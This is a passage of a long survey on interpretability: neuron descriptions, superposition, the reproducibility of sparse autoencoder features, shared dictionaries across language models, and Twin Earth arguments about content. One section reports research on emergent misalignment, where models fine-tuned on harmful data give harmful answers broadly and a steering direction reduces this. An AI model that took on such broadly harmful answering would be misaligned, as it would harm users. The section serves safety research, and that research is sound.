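Bolukbasi and colleagues' results for neuron 221 may not generalize to neurons inside a feed-forward layer. Neuron 221 is one of the 768 numbers in BERT's last layer, which are a running total that every layer adds to. The network does not process each of these numbers separately in a way that would encourage a concept to line up with one of them, whereas each neuron inside a feed-forward layer passes through its own nonlinear function. However, the GPT-2 XL neurons with poor descriptions were inside feed-forward layers, so having its own nonlinear function does not guarantee that a neuron has a single meaning.

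Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) argue in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* that the illusion probably doesn't affect some of these neurons. They studied neurons in late layers whose output weights closely match one word, such as "go", so that their activity makes that word more likely. Of 50 sets of the texts that most activated these neurons, 46 mixed at least three of the smaller collections that make up the Pile. However, Neo and colleagues looked only at the highest activations, and they selected the neurons for their clear effect on one word, so most neurons may have less clear meanings.

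The best recent evidence comes from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), in which Arora, Wu and colleagues looked for small sets of feed-forward neurons that account for a model's behaviour. On a test of whether Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, about 200 neurons were enough. Setting all the other feed-forward neurons to their average activations hardly changed the model's preference for the right verb form. Sets made from the outputs of the feed-forward layers, which are sums over many neurons, had to be about 100 times as large.

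They then gave the chat version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The automatic description of one neuron in layer 23 mentioned the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Multiplying only this neuron's activation by numbers between 0 and 2 was enough to switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for instance from Austin to Texas, in most examples. In 2023, Huang and colleagues had not found any task on which changing a single neuron had such an effect.

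This shows that one neuron can do a recognisable job, at least on questions of this form, but it may also do other jobs in other text. The neuron is also one of 257 that mattered for the Dallas question, from which the researchers picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions.

Systematic searches suggest that neurons devoted to one concept are rare. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, examined TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables, using hospital records. (A "grandmother cell" is a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother.) They measured how strongly each neuron was associated with each diagnosis, and defined a neuron's selectivity for a diagnosis as

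selectivity = association with this diagnosis / sum of its associations with all diagnoses.

The highest value was 0.73, where 1 would mean that the neuron was associated with nothing else. The best neuron-diagnosis pairs were statistically significant on only two of four prediction tasks. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026), a follow-up that used a newer version of TabPFN and a different measure of association, found that less than 1% of neurons were both significantly associated with particular diagnoses and selective for them.

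Selectivity also depends on the list of concepts. If a neuron has an association of 3 with one diagnosis and 1 with every other, its selectivity is 0.75 on a list of two diagnoses and about 0.12 on a list of 24. A high value may therefore only mean that the list was short.

### Checks for a claim about a neuron

Before concluding that a neuron encodes a concept, a researcher should:

1. Write the description using one collection of inputs and test it on several others.
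2. Include inputs from the neuron's whole range of activations, not just the highest.
3. Count both the inputs that fit the description but leave the neuron inactive and those that activate it without fitting.
4. Write inputs that keep the concept but change its usual wording or appearance, and inputs that do the opposite.
5. Repeat the tests on random directions and other neurons, to see how well the description fits them by accident.
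6. Change the neuron's activation and check that the output changes as the description predicts, in more than one kind of task.

To support the claim that neurons in two networks encode the same concept, both neurons should pass tests on the same inputs, including cases that separate the cues each neuron might be using. Neuron 221 fails when tested on a second collection of text. The capital neuron in Llama clearly affects the output, but it would still need testing on other kinds of questions and on text unrelated to capitals.

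## Why features share neurons, and whether sparse autoencoders separate them

Neurons often fail such checks because they respond to several unrelated things. One possible cause is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built networks small enough to work out when superposition happens, and found that it depends heavily on the training data. Two networks can therefore store the same features without having any units in common.

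Researchers use sparse autoencoders to separate features that share neurons. Even two autoencoders trained on the same network often learn different features, so some researchers' hope of finding the same features in every network now looks too optimistic.

### Two features in one unit

Each toy network receives a list of feature values, squeezes it into a smaller hidden layer and then rebuilds the list from that layer. If x is the list and W is the table of weights, then

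hidden activations = Wx

output = ReLU(Wᵀ × hidden activations + b),

where Wᵀ is the same table of weights used in reverse and b is a list of constants. Each feature is zero with a probability that the researchers set, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Training reduces the squared difference between output and input, and errors count for more on features that the researchers have marked as important.

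The smallest interesting case has two features and one hidden unit. One can work it out by hand if each feature is simply on (1) or off (0), the two are equally important, each is on with probability p regardless of the other, and there are no constants. Suppose the weights are 1 and −1. The hidden activation is then the first feature minus the second:

| Features that are on | Hidden activation | Output | Squared error |
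|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Second only | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

The network makes a mistake only when both features are on, which happens with probability p², so the expected squared error is 2p². This requires the ReLU, because without it the output for the second feature would be −1 whenever only the first was on. Elhage and colleagues found that networks without a ReLU never store more features than they have units.

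If the weights were 1 and 0 instead, the unit would represent only the first feature. The output for the second feature would always be 0, which is wrong by 1 whenever that feature is on, so the expected error would be p. Sharing the unit is better than dropping a feature when 2p² is less than p, or equivalently when p is below one half.

Elhage and colleagues compare these two arrangements. A third sets both weights to about 0.71 (the square root of one half). The outputs are then correct when both features are on. When only one is on, both outputs are 1/2 and the squared error is 1/2. The expected error is p − p².

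| p | Opposite weights | One feature dropped | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 1.28 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

Rare features share the unit with opposite signs, while common ones blend into a unit that responds to both. For a feature to get the unit to itself, the example needs constants in the output and features of unequal importance, both of which the original experiments include. The constants lower the error from dropping a feature to p − p², the same as the error from blending. If one of two common features is then more important, the best solution gives it the whole unit. Elhage and colleagues found a sharp switch between sharing and not sharing as they changed how rare and how important the features were.

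How often the features occur together also matters. Suppose dogs and balls each appear in a tenth of the pictures. If they never appear together, opposite weights cause no error. If they appear together in 9% of the pictures, opposite weights give an error of 2 × 0.09 = 0.18, while equal weights give an error of only 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01. So a network trained on the first set of pictures would have a unit for dogs minus balls, and a network trained on the second would have a unit for dogs plus balls, although each object was equally common in both sets.

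These two units carry information about the same two features, but someone who tried to match them by correlation would find no relationship if the two objects were equally common in the test collection. The covariance of "dogs minus balls" with "dogs plus balls" is the variance of dogs minus the variance of balls. In that case it is zero, and so is the correlation.

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features in two units. When the features were always active, the network kept only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with a value of 1 adds about 0.31 (cos 72°) to each neighbour's output, and a negative constant can remove this interference. At most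 one of the five directions can line up with a unit, so at least four of the features are spread over both units.

Layers in real networks have hundreds or thousands of units, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units. This leaves plenty of room for superposition, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of what they found in toy networks carries over to real ones.

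### Sharing by accident

Features can also share a unit when there are enough units for each feature to have its own. In *Incidental polysemanticity*, Lecomte and colleagues trained a toy network much like the one above, but with a penalty on the hidden activations that favours storing each feature in a single unit. This is usually the unit whose random initial weights connected it most strongly to the feature. If the same unit starts with the strongest connection to two features, it may end up storing both.

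With 100 features and 1,000 units, there are 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting with their strongest weights on the same unit, so about five pairs collide. In half of these cases the two weights have the same sign, and interference drives at least one feature out of the unit. In the other half the signs are opposite and both features can stay, which leaves two or three shared units even though at least 900 units are free. The number of shared units in their experiments followed this prediction. Making the layer somewhat larger doesn't solve the problem, since it takes about 10,000 units to bring the expected number of collisions down to one half. A later workshop paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, reports that noise in the activations can have the same effect as the penalty.

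A reader objected that the training inputs contained only one feature at a time, so sharing a unit never caused an error, and predicted that accidental sharing would become much rarer, and perhaps disappear, if features sometimes occurred together. One of the team replied that unrelated features seldom occur together in real data either, but agreed that someone should test this. The two-feature example partly supports the objection, because the loss from opposite weights is twice the probability that both features are on. Even if that loss is small, separating the features is the better solution when the network has spare units, though training may not find it.

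The two causes are hard to tell apart from a neuron's responses alone. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that a list of the things a neuron responds to isn't evidence of superposition, and that demonstrating it requires showing that more features can be recovered from the layer than it has units. Accidental sharing causes more trouble when comparing networks, because it depends on the random initialization. Two networks trained on identical data but initialized differently would pair up different features, which may partly explain why so few neurons in the GPT-2 models had a counterpart.

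### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are directions and not units, a researcher needs a way to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder learns them from the activations of a finished network, whose own weights stay fixed. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, describe the standard version, which works as follows:

1. Run text through the finished network and record the activations of one layer for each token. Call one such list x and suppose it has n numbers.
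2. Compute a longer list f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc). It has m numbers, where m is usually much larger than n, and each is the strength of one entry in a dictionary.
3. Rebuild the activations as x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the layer, so x̂ is a constant plus a sum of directions, each multiplied by its strength.
4. Adjust both tables of weights to reduce

loss = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m).

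The first term of the loss is the error in rebuilding the activations, and the second is a penalty on the strengths, weighted by λ. Most versions keep every direction at length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

The penalty favours descriptions with few active entries. Suppose a layer has two units and often produces the activations (3, 4). A dictionary with one direction per unit needs strengths of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. A dictionary that contains the direction (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild the same activations with a single strength of 5, for a penalty of 5λ. If the network represents lamps as (3, 4), the autoencoder then has a lamp direction even though no single unit in the network represents lamps. A popular variant called TopK has no penalty and instead sets all but the k largest strengths to zero.

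It was natural to hope that the directions would be common to all networks. If different networks store the same features and only mix them differently across their units, undoing the mixing should produce the same list of features each time. Some researchers also wanted to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model" and use the list for safety checks, such as making sure that a model never lies. Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that this plan seems to assume there is one correct list.

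The autoencoder may also fail to undo the mixing. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues from theory that an autoencoder will combine features that often occur together, even if they are uncorrelated. Similarly, in the two-feature example at p = 0.8, the features are independent and therefore uncorrelated, but both are on 64% of the time, and the solution with the lowest loss blends them.

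### One network, many dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose tested the assumption by training two autoencoders, each with 32,768 directions, on the same layer of the language model Pythia-160M. Both learned from the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in their random starting weights.

To compare the two dictionaries, they used an algorithm that pairs entries one to one to maximize total similarity, measured by the cosine of the angle between two directions. The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. They ran the algorithm once on the weights leading into the entries and once on the weights leading out. They counted an entry as shared if it got the same partner both times and both cosines were at least 0.7. This threshold allows an angle of up to 46 degrees, which is lenient for calling two directions the same, but random directions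 in a space with hundreds of dimensions are typically much further apart.

The two autoencoders shared only 42% of their dictionary entries. The researchers then trained seven more, and about 35% of the entries in an average dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight. Two autoencoders with about 131,000 entries each, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their entries, while smaller dictionaries shared a larger fraction.

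Some of the unmatched entries are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatic description scored 0.865 out of 1. Its closest partner in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words. Someone who trained only the second autoencoder might have concluded that the network has no feature for such citations. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a layer's activations but not a complete list of the features the network uses.

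The type of autoencoder makes a large difference. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 directions, and counted how often each direction reappeared in the others. A direction counted as reappearing if it had a cosine of at least 0.7 with any direction in the other autoencoder. On average, a direction reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. Most directions reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none.

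They also compared other types of autoencoder. Here are three with about 60 active entries per token. The JumpReLU variant learns a separate threshold for each entry. Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder rebuilds the activations, with a maximum of 1.

| Type | Explained variance | Directions in at least 95% of other runs | Directions in at most 5% of other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
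| Standard (ReLU with penalty) | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The three rows describe the same layer of the same network, yet TopK produces thirty times as many unstable directions as the standard type, although the standard type reconstructs the activations less well. With longer training, the unstable fraction of the TopK dictionaries fell at first but then levelled off, and it was still about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

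### Unstable directions in a stable subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable directions are active on fewer tokens than the stable ones (0.18% on average, compared with 0.44%) and respond more often to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. To compare the importance of the two kinds, the researchers set groups of each to zero, using four times as many unstable directions as stable ones to make up for their lower activity. Removing the unstable ones still had much less effect on the reconstructed activations and on GPT-2's predictions.

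The unstable directions are reproducible as a group, which suggests they are not just noise. Across runs, they lie mostly in the same subspace (a limited part of the activation space), even though few of the individual directions match.

A test with artificial data shows how this can happen. The researchers created 100 features in a 32-dimensional space. They gave 80 of them separate directions and crowded the other 20 into a single plane, then trained several autoencoders on sums of eight features. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The autoencoders did partly recover the plane containing those 20. Many different sets of directions describe a crowded plane about equally well, so the random start determines which set a run finds. The same was true of the four rotatable units in the circle example. Gerasimov and colleagues caution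 that some unstable directions in real models may have other causes.

Every run used the same network, so the disagreement can't come from differences in its training. The agreement does depend on what the network has learned, because the stable fraction collapsed when the team repeated the experiment on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic descriptions of the directions could still score highly on the untrained network, so a high score doesn't show that a direction reflects anything the network learned.

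Brzozowski and Chung provide more evidence that much of the disagreement comes from the autoencoder. In a standard autoencoder, the weights leading into an entry and those leading out of it can point in different directions. They forced the dot product of these two sets of weights to equal 1 for every entry. Autoencoders with this constraint agreed better across random starts, although the underlying network was unchanged.

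Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that an autoencoder finds one set of directions that reconstructs the activations well, but does not show that no other set would. Claiming that a direction is *the* feature the network uses would require ruling out the alternatives.

### Different data for the autoencoder

The text used to train an autoencoder also affects the result, even though the network itself never learns from that text. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with a reference trained on 500 million. They used the same criteria for a shared entry as Paulo and Belrose. These are the results for one layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B, where BatchTopK is a close relative of TopK:

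| Tokens | Standard: same partner both times | Standard: shared | BatchTopK: same partner both times | BatchTopK: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% | 83.5% | 28.9% |

The autoencoders trained on little data still rebuilt the activations almost as well as the reference did, and their single entries were about as useful for recognising a given concept. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that good functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features. Two dictionaries can do the same job with different directions, as two networks can with different units.

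An entry can have the same partner in both pairings and still respond to different inputs from that partner if their directions differ. For example, one entry trained on 5 million tokens responded to medical topics, particularly cancer, while its partner in the reference dictionary responded to mathematical expressions and computer code. The cosine between them was about 0.5.

Even the modest agreement in the table may be partly due to the autoencoders starting from the same random weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched features have the same position in both dictionaries, such as number 2,782. This would be very unlikely if each autoencoder had started from its own random weights, so they probably started from the same ones. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about earlier work that matched directions across the layers of Gemma 2, because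 all of those autoencoders used the same random seed.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, 2026) are more hopeful. They assume that each activation is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a very large set. They prove that, under certain conditions, a small dictionary will contain the most common of these features and larger dictionaries will add rarer ones. Two dictionaries trained on different text should then share the features that occur often in both texts.

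They explain the idea with the example of someone who has room for only a few words and sees a tree next to a sidewalk every day. A single word for "sidewalk-tree" would be efficient at first. But to describe a tree on its own, the person would need a second word meaning "without the sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would take up no more space than those two. Limited vocabularies therefore tend to contain the basic concepts, regardless of what someone sees most often.

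To test this, Peng and colleagues used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 entries on five collections of text, including one made up only of datasets built from Wikipedia and one that excluded them. Between 26% and 59% of the directions were shared at a cosine of 0.7. For comparison, the median was 1% and the maximum 15% for directions found by principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. In a separate test of dictionary size, about 70% of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 entries reappeared in all five larger ones.

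So between 41% and 74% of the directions were not shared when the text changed. This is roughly the range that Paulo and Belrose found when only the random start changed, though the networks and dictionary sizes differed. The change of text may therefore have added little to the usual variation between runs.

Small dictionaries also contained mixtures. In the dictionary with 4,096 entries, one direction was active for mathematical transforms, the Transformers franchise and electrical transformers. In a dictionary with 131,072 entries, these had mostly separate directions. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) warns that inputs which seem to show a mixture of concepts may only share a word. These inputs largely do, so the small dictionary's direction could have been responding to the string "transform" rather than to three concepts.

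These results imply that anyone comparing two networks trained on different data should train both autoencoders on the same text. If each autoencoder is trained on its own network's training data, some features that both networks have will appear in only one dictionary because they were rare in the other autoencoder's text.

### Dictionaries for several models

The cosine between dictionary directions from separately trained networks is meaningless, because the networks' units have no common order. To compare the dictionaries, researchers can instead run the same text through both networks and correlate how strongly their entries activate.

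Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired entries across language models in this way and compared how the paired directions are arranged. They found that the spaces were similar across models, even though the individual entries corresponded only partly. As in Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks, the arrangement can be similar without the parts matching.

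Part of any mismatch between two networks must come from the autoencoders. To find out how much, a researcher could train several autoencoders on each network and use the same measure to compare their dictionaries within and between networks. If two dictionaries for the same network shared 42% of their entries and two for different networks shared 40%, the networks themselves would account for very little of the mismatch. If the second figure were 10%, there would be good reason to think the networks have different features.

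*SharedSAE* takes another approach, training one dictionary for several models at once. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, did this with four language models from different families (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3), each with roughly a billion parameters:

1. Divide the text into pieces that end at the same place in all four models, which split words differently, and record each model's activations at the end of every piece.
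2. Give each model its own encoder, which turns its activations into strengths for the same list of dictionary entries.
3. Rescale the four lists of strengths so that no model dominates, add them up and keep only the entries with the highest totals. Half the time, let one randomly chosen model make the selection alone.
4. Give each model its own decoder. Train it to rebuild that model's activations from the model's own strengths and also from those of each other model.

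Because of the random selection in step 3, the finished dictionary can be used with a single model. Used this way, its average explained variance was 0.803, which is 96.6% of the 0.831 reached by autoencoders trained on each model separately. The correlation between the same entry's strengths in two models was 1.8 times as high as for entries matched after separate training. Descriptions written once for the shared entries also worked across the models.

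This contrasts sharply with the 30% or 42% of entries shared between two autoencoders for one network. Separate autoencoders probably choose different descriptions from many that are about equally good, while joint training makes them settle on the same one. If so, most failures to match would come from the autoencoders rather than from differences between the networks.

However, joint training also rewards agreement directly. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, which play much the same role as the joining layer in stitching. If two cues nearly always occur together, such as the vocabulary and style of medical abstracts, training can assign one model's direction for the vocabulary and another model's direction for the style to the same dictionary entry. The difference would go unnoticed until someone tested the dictionary on text with only one of the cues, such as a medical joke or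 an abstract about bridges. Ognev and colleagues claim only that a shared dictionary can be learned for the models they tested.

It may not be possible to connect all models through a common space. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, connected five language models this way, so that a single autoencoder or classifier can serve all of them. They first screened the candidates by fitting a linear map from each model's activations to those of a Llama model and checking how often the mapped activations matched the right text among 4,096. The models they kept scored at least 90%, and the ones they rejected scored 5% or less.

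Classifiers transferred well among the compatible models. Kim and colleagues trained classifiers for nine kinds of text, including refusals and toxic text, on the shared activations of four models. They then connected OLMo without changing the shared space or the classifiers. The average score was 0.959 for OLMo and 0.966 for the original four, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The bias classifier scored lower on OLMo, at 0.853, compared with at least 0.956 on the other models. The large gap in the screening scores suggests that some pairs of language models differ in ways that a linear map cannot correct for, and those are the pairs where we would most like to know whether the features differ.

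### Models fine-tuned on different harmful data

The models in these comparisons differ in design and size as well as training text. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) changed the data more selectively in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. Emergent misalignment is a side effect of fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. For instance, a chat model trained to give bad medical advice may also start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to medicine.

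The researchers took one such model and subtracted its average activations during harmless answers from those during harmful ones. The result is a direction for misaligned behaviour. They then removed this direction from the activations of other models that had learned from different harmful datasets. If v is the direction, scaled to a length of 1, and a is a list of activations, the new activations are

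a − (a · v)v.

For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8) and a = (5, 10), then a · v = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. Subtracting 11v from a gives the new activations (−1.6, 1.2), which have no component along v. Removing the direction greatly reduced harmful answers in the other models too.

This is better evidence of a shared function than a correlation, because the intervention changed what the models did. The direction is also a simple difference of averages, so it doesn't depend on the randomness of sparse autoencoders. At first sight, this is a clear case of different data leading to the same internal feature.

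But all the models started from the same base model, whose enormous training set surely included many descriptions of harmful behaviour. The direction may have formed during that earlier training, and fine-tuning on bad medical advice or other harmful examples may only have made the models use it more. In that case, most of the training behind the direction is the same in every model. The shared base is also why the researchers could apply a direction from one model directly to another, since the units still correspond after light fine-tuning.

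Fine-tuning did leave some traces of its particular data. One of the models had only nine small trainable additions, called adapters, of which six contributed to misaligned behaviour in general and two did so only in the subject area of the fine-tuning data. Testing whether the shared direction depends on the common base would require repeating the experiment with base models trained separately on different text. A linear map fitted on harmless text could carry the direction from one model to the other, and removing it there should again reduce the harmful answers.

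## Whether a different training history gives a unit a different meaning

The units trained on lemons and on wax lemons differ only in their histories, and no experiment on the networks can tell them apart. Their histories might still affect what the units stand for, and philosophers have argued about a very similar question since the 1970s.

### Twin Earth and its network version

The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. XYZ looks the same as water, and people use it in the same ways. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, Putnam set the story in 1750, before anyone on either planet could have discovered the difference. A person on Earth and an exact double on Twin Earth both call their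 liquid "water", and they are in the same psychological state. Putnam concluded that the word still refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, so its meaning depends on more than what is in the speaker's head.

The same thought experiment can be applied to neural networks. Suppose engineers on Earth train an image network to recognise water, and engineers on Twin Earth train a network of the same design on photographs of XYZ. The photographs match pixel for pixel, and both teams start from the same weights and present the photographs in the same order. Because training is only arithmetic, the two networks end up with identical weights. Each has a unit, W, that is active for pictures of a clear liquid. Every input produces the same activation in both, and every intervention has the same effect. The units differ only in whether the photographs used to train them were of water or XYZ.

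One can use this pair to argue that sameness of function does not guarantee sameness of content, where content means what a unit stands for:

1. A unit's content depends partly on the things it was trained on, so that replacing water with XYZ can change it.
2. Two units can have the same function even though different things shaped them.
3. Therefore two units with the same function can have different contents.

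The first premise has to be this specific because a unit's history also includes the order of the photographs and the make of the camera, and hardly anyone would say that these change what the unit stands for.

### Objections to the premises

Whether the two W units have the same function depends on whether function includes relations to things outside the network. Some philosophers use "long-armed" roles, which extend beyond the system to things in the world. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, mentions them as one way to connect a language model's states to the world. On this definition, W has a different role on each planet, because the causal chain starts with a different liquid, and the argument fails at its second step. But function then differs along with content only because the definition counts the surroundings as part of the function,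 and a researcher who examined just the networks would still find no difference.

Most objections concern the first premise. Eddy Zemach doubted that people in 1750 could have singled out H₂O by pointing at the liquid around them, and thought Putnam had just stipulated that they did. Several critics conclude that the doubles mean the same thing. W responds equally to both liquids, so "clear liquid" seems to describe its content better than "H₂O" or "XYZ".

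Putnam argued that people use "water" for whatever is the same liquid as the samples around them, even if nobody yet knows what that liquid is. An image network has no such practice of its own, but the people who labelled its photographs do. In Tyler Burge's version of the argument, Bert believes he has arthritis in his thigh, which is false because in his community the word covers only diseases of the joints. His physical double, Ernie, lives where the word also covers diseases of the muscles. Burge held that they have different beliefs because their communities use the word differently. Similarly, W's content might come from the people who wrote the labels. It's less clear where the content would come from in a network trained without labels.

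Jerry Fodor and Colin McGinn objected that the difference explains nothing. Psychologists would explain the two doubles' behaviour in the same way, whether their water is H₂O or XYZ. This is even clearer for the networks, where the same numbers cause the same outputs. Burge and others replied that local causes can explain behaviour even if relations to distant things determine content.

People's intuitions do not settle the dispute. Reactions varied when experimental philosophers tested such thought experiments, and four of these philosophers concluded that intuitions "continue to underdetermine" which theory of reference is correct. The first premise therefore needs support from a theory of what gives internal states their content.

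### Information and where a unit is used

Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that most such theories rely on information (what a state correlates with) or use (what the state leads the system to do). Interpretability researchers can test for both without looking at the training data.

The philosopher Fred Dretske developed an informational theory of representation in 1981. In the simplest version, a state represents whatever it carries information about. But smoke carries information about fire without representing it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes that Dretske also required a representation to play a content-bearing role in a system's processing.

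Smith and colleagues showed with coloured digits that what a unit carries information about depends on its surroundings. On the simple informational theory, W's content therefore depends on where the network is used. W carries information about water on Earth, but if someone moves the Earth network to Twin Earth, W carries information about XYZ instead. Two W units running side by side have the same content, whatever data their networks were trained on, so the theory does not support the first premise.

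The view that a state represents whatever it correlates with also has trouble accounting for mistakes. *The Concept of Representation in ML*, a July 2026 paper by Gilad Landau and Aviv Keren, explains this with what Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose a state that is normally active for dogs is sometimes active for a horse in poor light. On this view, the state seems to represent "dog, or horse in poor light", so it would be correct about the horse and could never be wrong.

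### Purposes, and the frog's fly detector

Teleological theories solve this by adding a purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes them as theories on which content depends at least partly on functions, in the sense that a heart's function is to pump blood. Calling this kind of function a "purpose" avoids confusion with what a unit does. The purpose comes from evolution or learning, and a state whose purpose is to detect dogs is wrong when it responds to the horse.

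These theories make history essential, so they are the natural support for the first premise. But it is often unclear which purpose a history supports, as the usual example of a frog shows. Cells in the frog's visual system respond to small dark moving things, and the frog snaps at these things with its tongue. In its natural surroundings, most of them are flies, but the frog also snaps at a small pellet. The cells' response to the pellet is a mistake if they represent flies, but correct if they represent small dark moving things.

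Evolution would have favoured the same cells under either description. Fodor made this objection in 1990, and many philosophers have tried to answer it. According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, the consensus seems to be that none of the answers is convincing.

Two well-known teleological theories favour different answers. On Karen Neander's theory, as Collier summarises it in *Seeing Past Causes*, a simple perceptual state represents F if its purpose is to be caused by F. The smallness, darkness and movement trigger the frog's cells, so they are the natural content. On Ruth Millikan's theory, content depends instead on the "consumer", the part of the system that responds to the state. *Teleosemantics* (2016) gives the example of a monkey's alarm call, whose content depends on the circumstances in which the other monkeys' response would be appropriate. The frog's snapping is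 appropriate when it catches food, so on this theory the cells represent something like flies or food.

The two water networks raise the same problem as the frog. W is triggered by the look of the liquid, which is the same on both planets. On Neander's theory, both units therefore plausibly represent that look, so they have the same content despite their different histories. On Millikan's theory, W's content depends on what made the later layers' response successful during training. The frog benefits from the fly by eating it, but the network gets no benefit from water. Its score depended only on whether its output matched the label, and would have been the same for any liquid that people labelled "water". On this theory, W therefore represents H₂O only if the labels already represented H₂O.

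So even if a unit's content depends on its history, the two units don't necessarily have different contents. The first premise also requires an answer to the question about the frog, which for W has to be the liquid rather than its appearance.

### Roles and structures

On a functional-role theory, a state's content comes from its place in the system, including what leads to it and what follows from it. If that role includes nothing beyond the network's inputs and outputs, the two W units have the same content. A unit for red and a unit for 0 have different contents, because a 7 on a red background activates only the red unit.

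Structural theories base content on a correspondence between the arrangement of a network's activations and the arrangement of things in the world, such as the similarities between colours. Churchland defended a similar view against Fodor and Lepore. On these theories, the W units have the same content because their networks have identical geometry.

A structural theory alone leaves too many possible meanings open. If a layer has ten clusters of activations, all equally far apart, there are 3,628,800 ways to pair them with ten digits, and each preserves the distances. The clusters could correspond just as well to ten colours. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that such correspondences are trivial to find and can fix reference only together with causal and historical relations. They allow a possible exception for words like "and" and "or", whose meaning lies entirely in their relations to other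 expressions.

| Theory | The two W units | A unit for red and a unit for 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | Same content in the same surroundings | Different, unless the two always occur together |
| Teleological, Neander | Same, if the look of the liquid is the relevant cause | Different |
| Teleological, Millikan | Different, if the labels refer to different liquids | Different |
| Functional role within the network | Same | Different |
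| Structural | Same | Possibly the same |

The last column applies if the unit for red comes from a network trained to name colours and the unit for 0 from one trained to name digits. If both networks learned from images in which red and 0 always occur together, Millikan's theory has the same difficulty as with the frog, because "red" and "0" describe the successful cases equally well.

### Copies, accidents and imitation

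If someone copies the Earth network's weights to another computer, the copy has never gone through training. Nearly every model in use is such a copy, so a theory that gave content only to the original would deny it to almost all of them. A defender of purpose-based theories can reply that copies inherit their purposes from the original, much as a newly hatched frog inherits its cells' purposes from its ancestors. Harding adds that selection also works on whole populations of models, because people stop using the less successful ones.

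Further training is harder to accommodate. Paul Boghossian imagined moving people between Earth and Twin Earth without their knowledge, and Burge held that the contents of their thoughts would change gradually. Suppose the copy goes to Twin Earth, where engineers continue training it on photographs of XYZ. If the network already fits these photographs perfectly, training doesn't change any weights. If W nevertheless comes to represent XYZ, its content has changed without any change in the network. Some philosophers would accept this, but it would then be odd to look for content inside a network.

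Donald Davidson's Swampman is an extreme case of a missing history. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact physical duplicate of a human being. In the network version, a random number generator happens to produce the weights of the Earth network. On a functional-role or structural theory, the random network's W has the same content as the trained network's. On a classical teleological theory it has no content, even though the random network recognises water just as well. Those who think history matters can reply that the trained network's success has an explanation, while the random network's is a coincidence.

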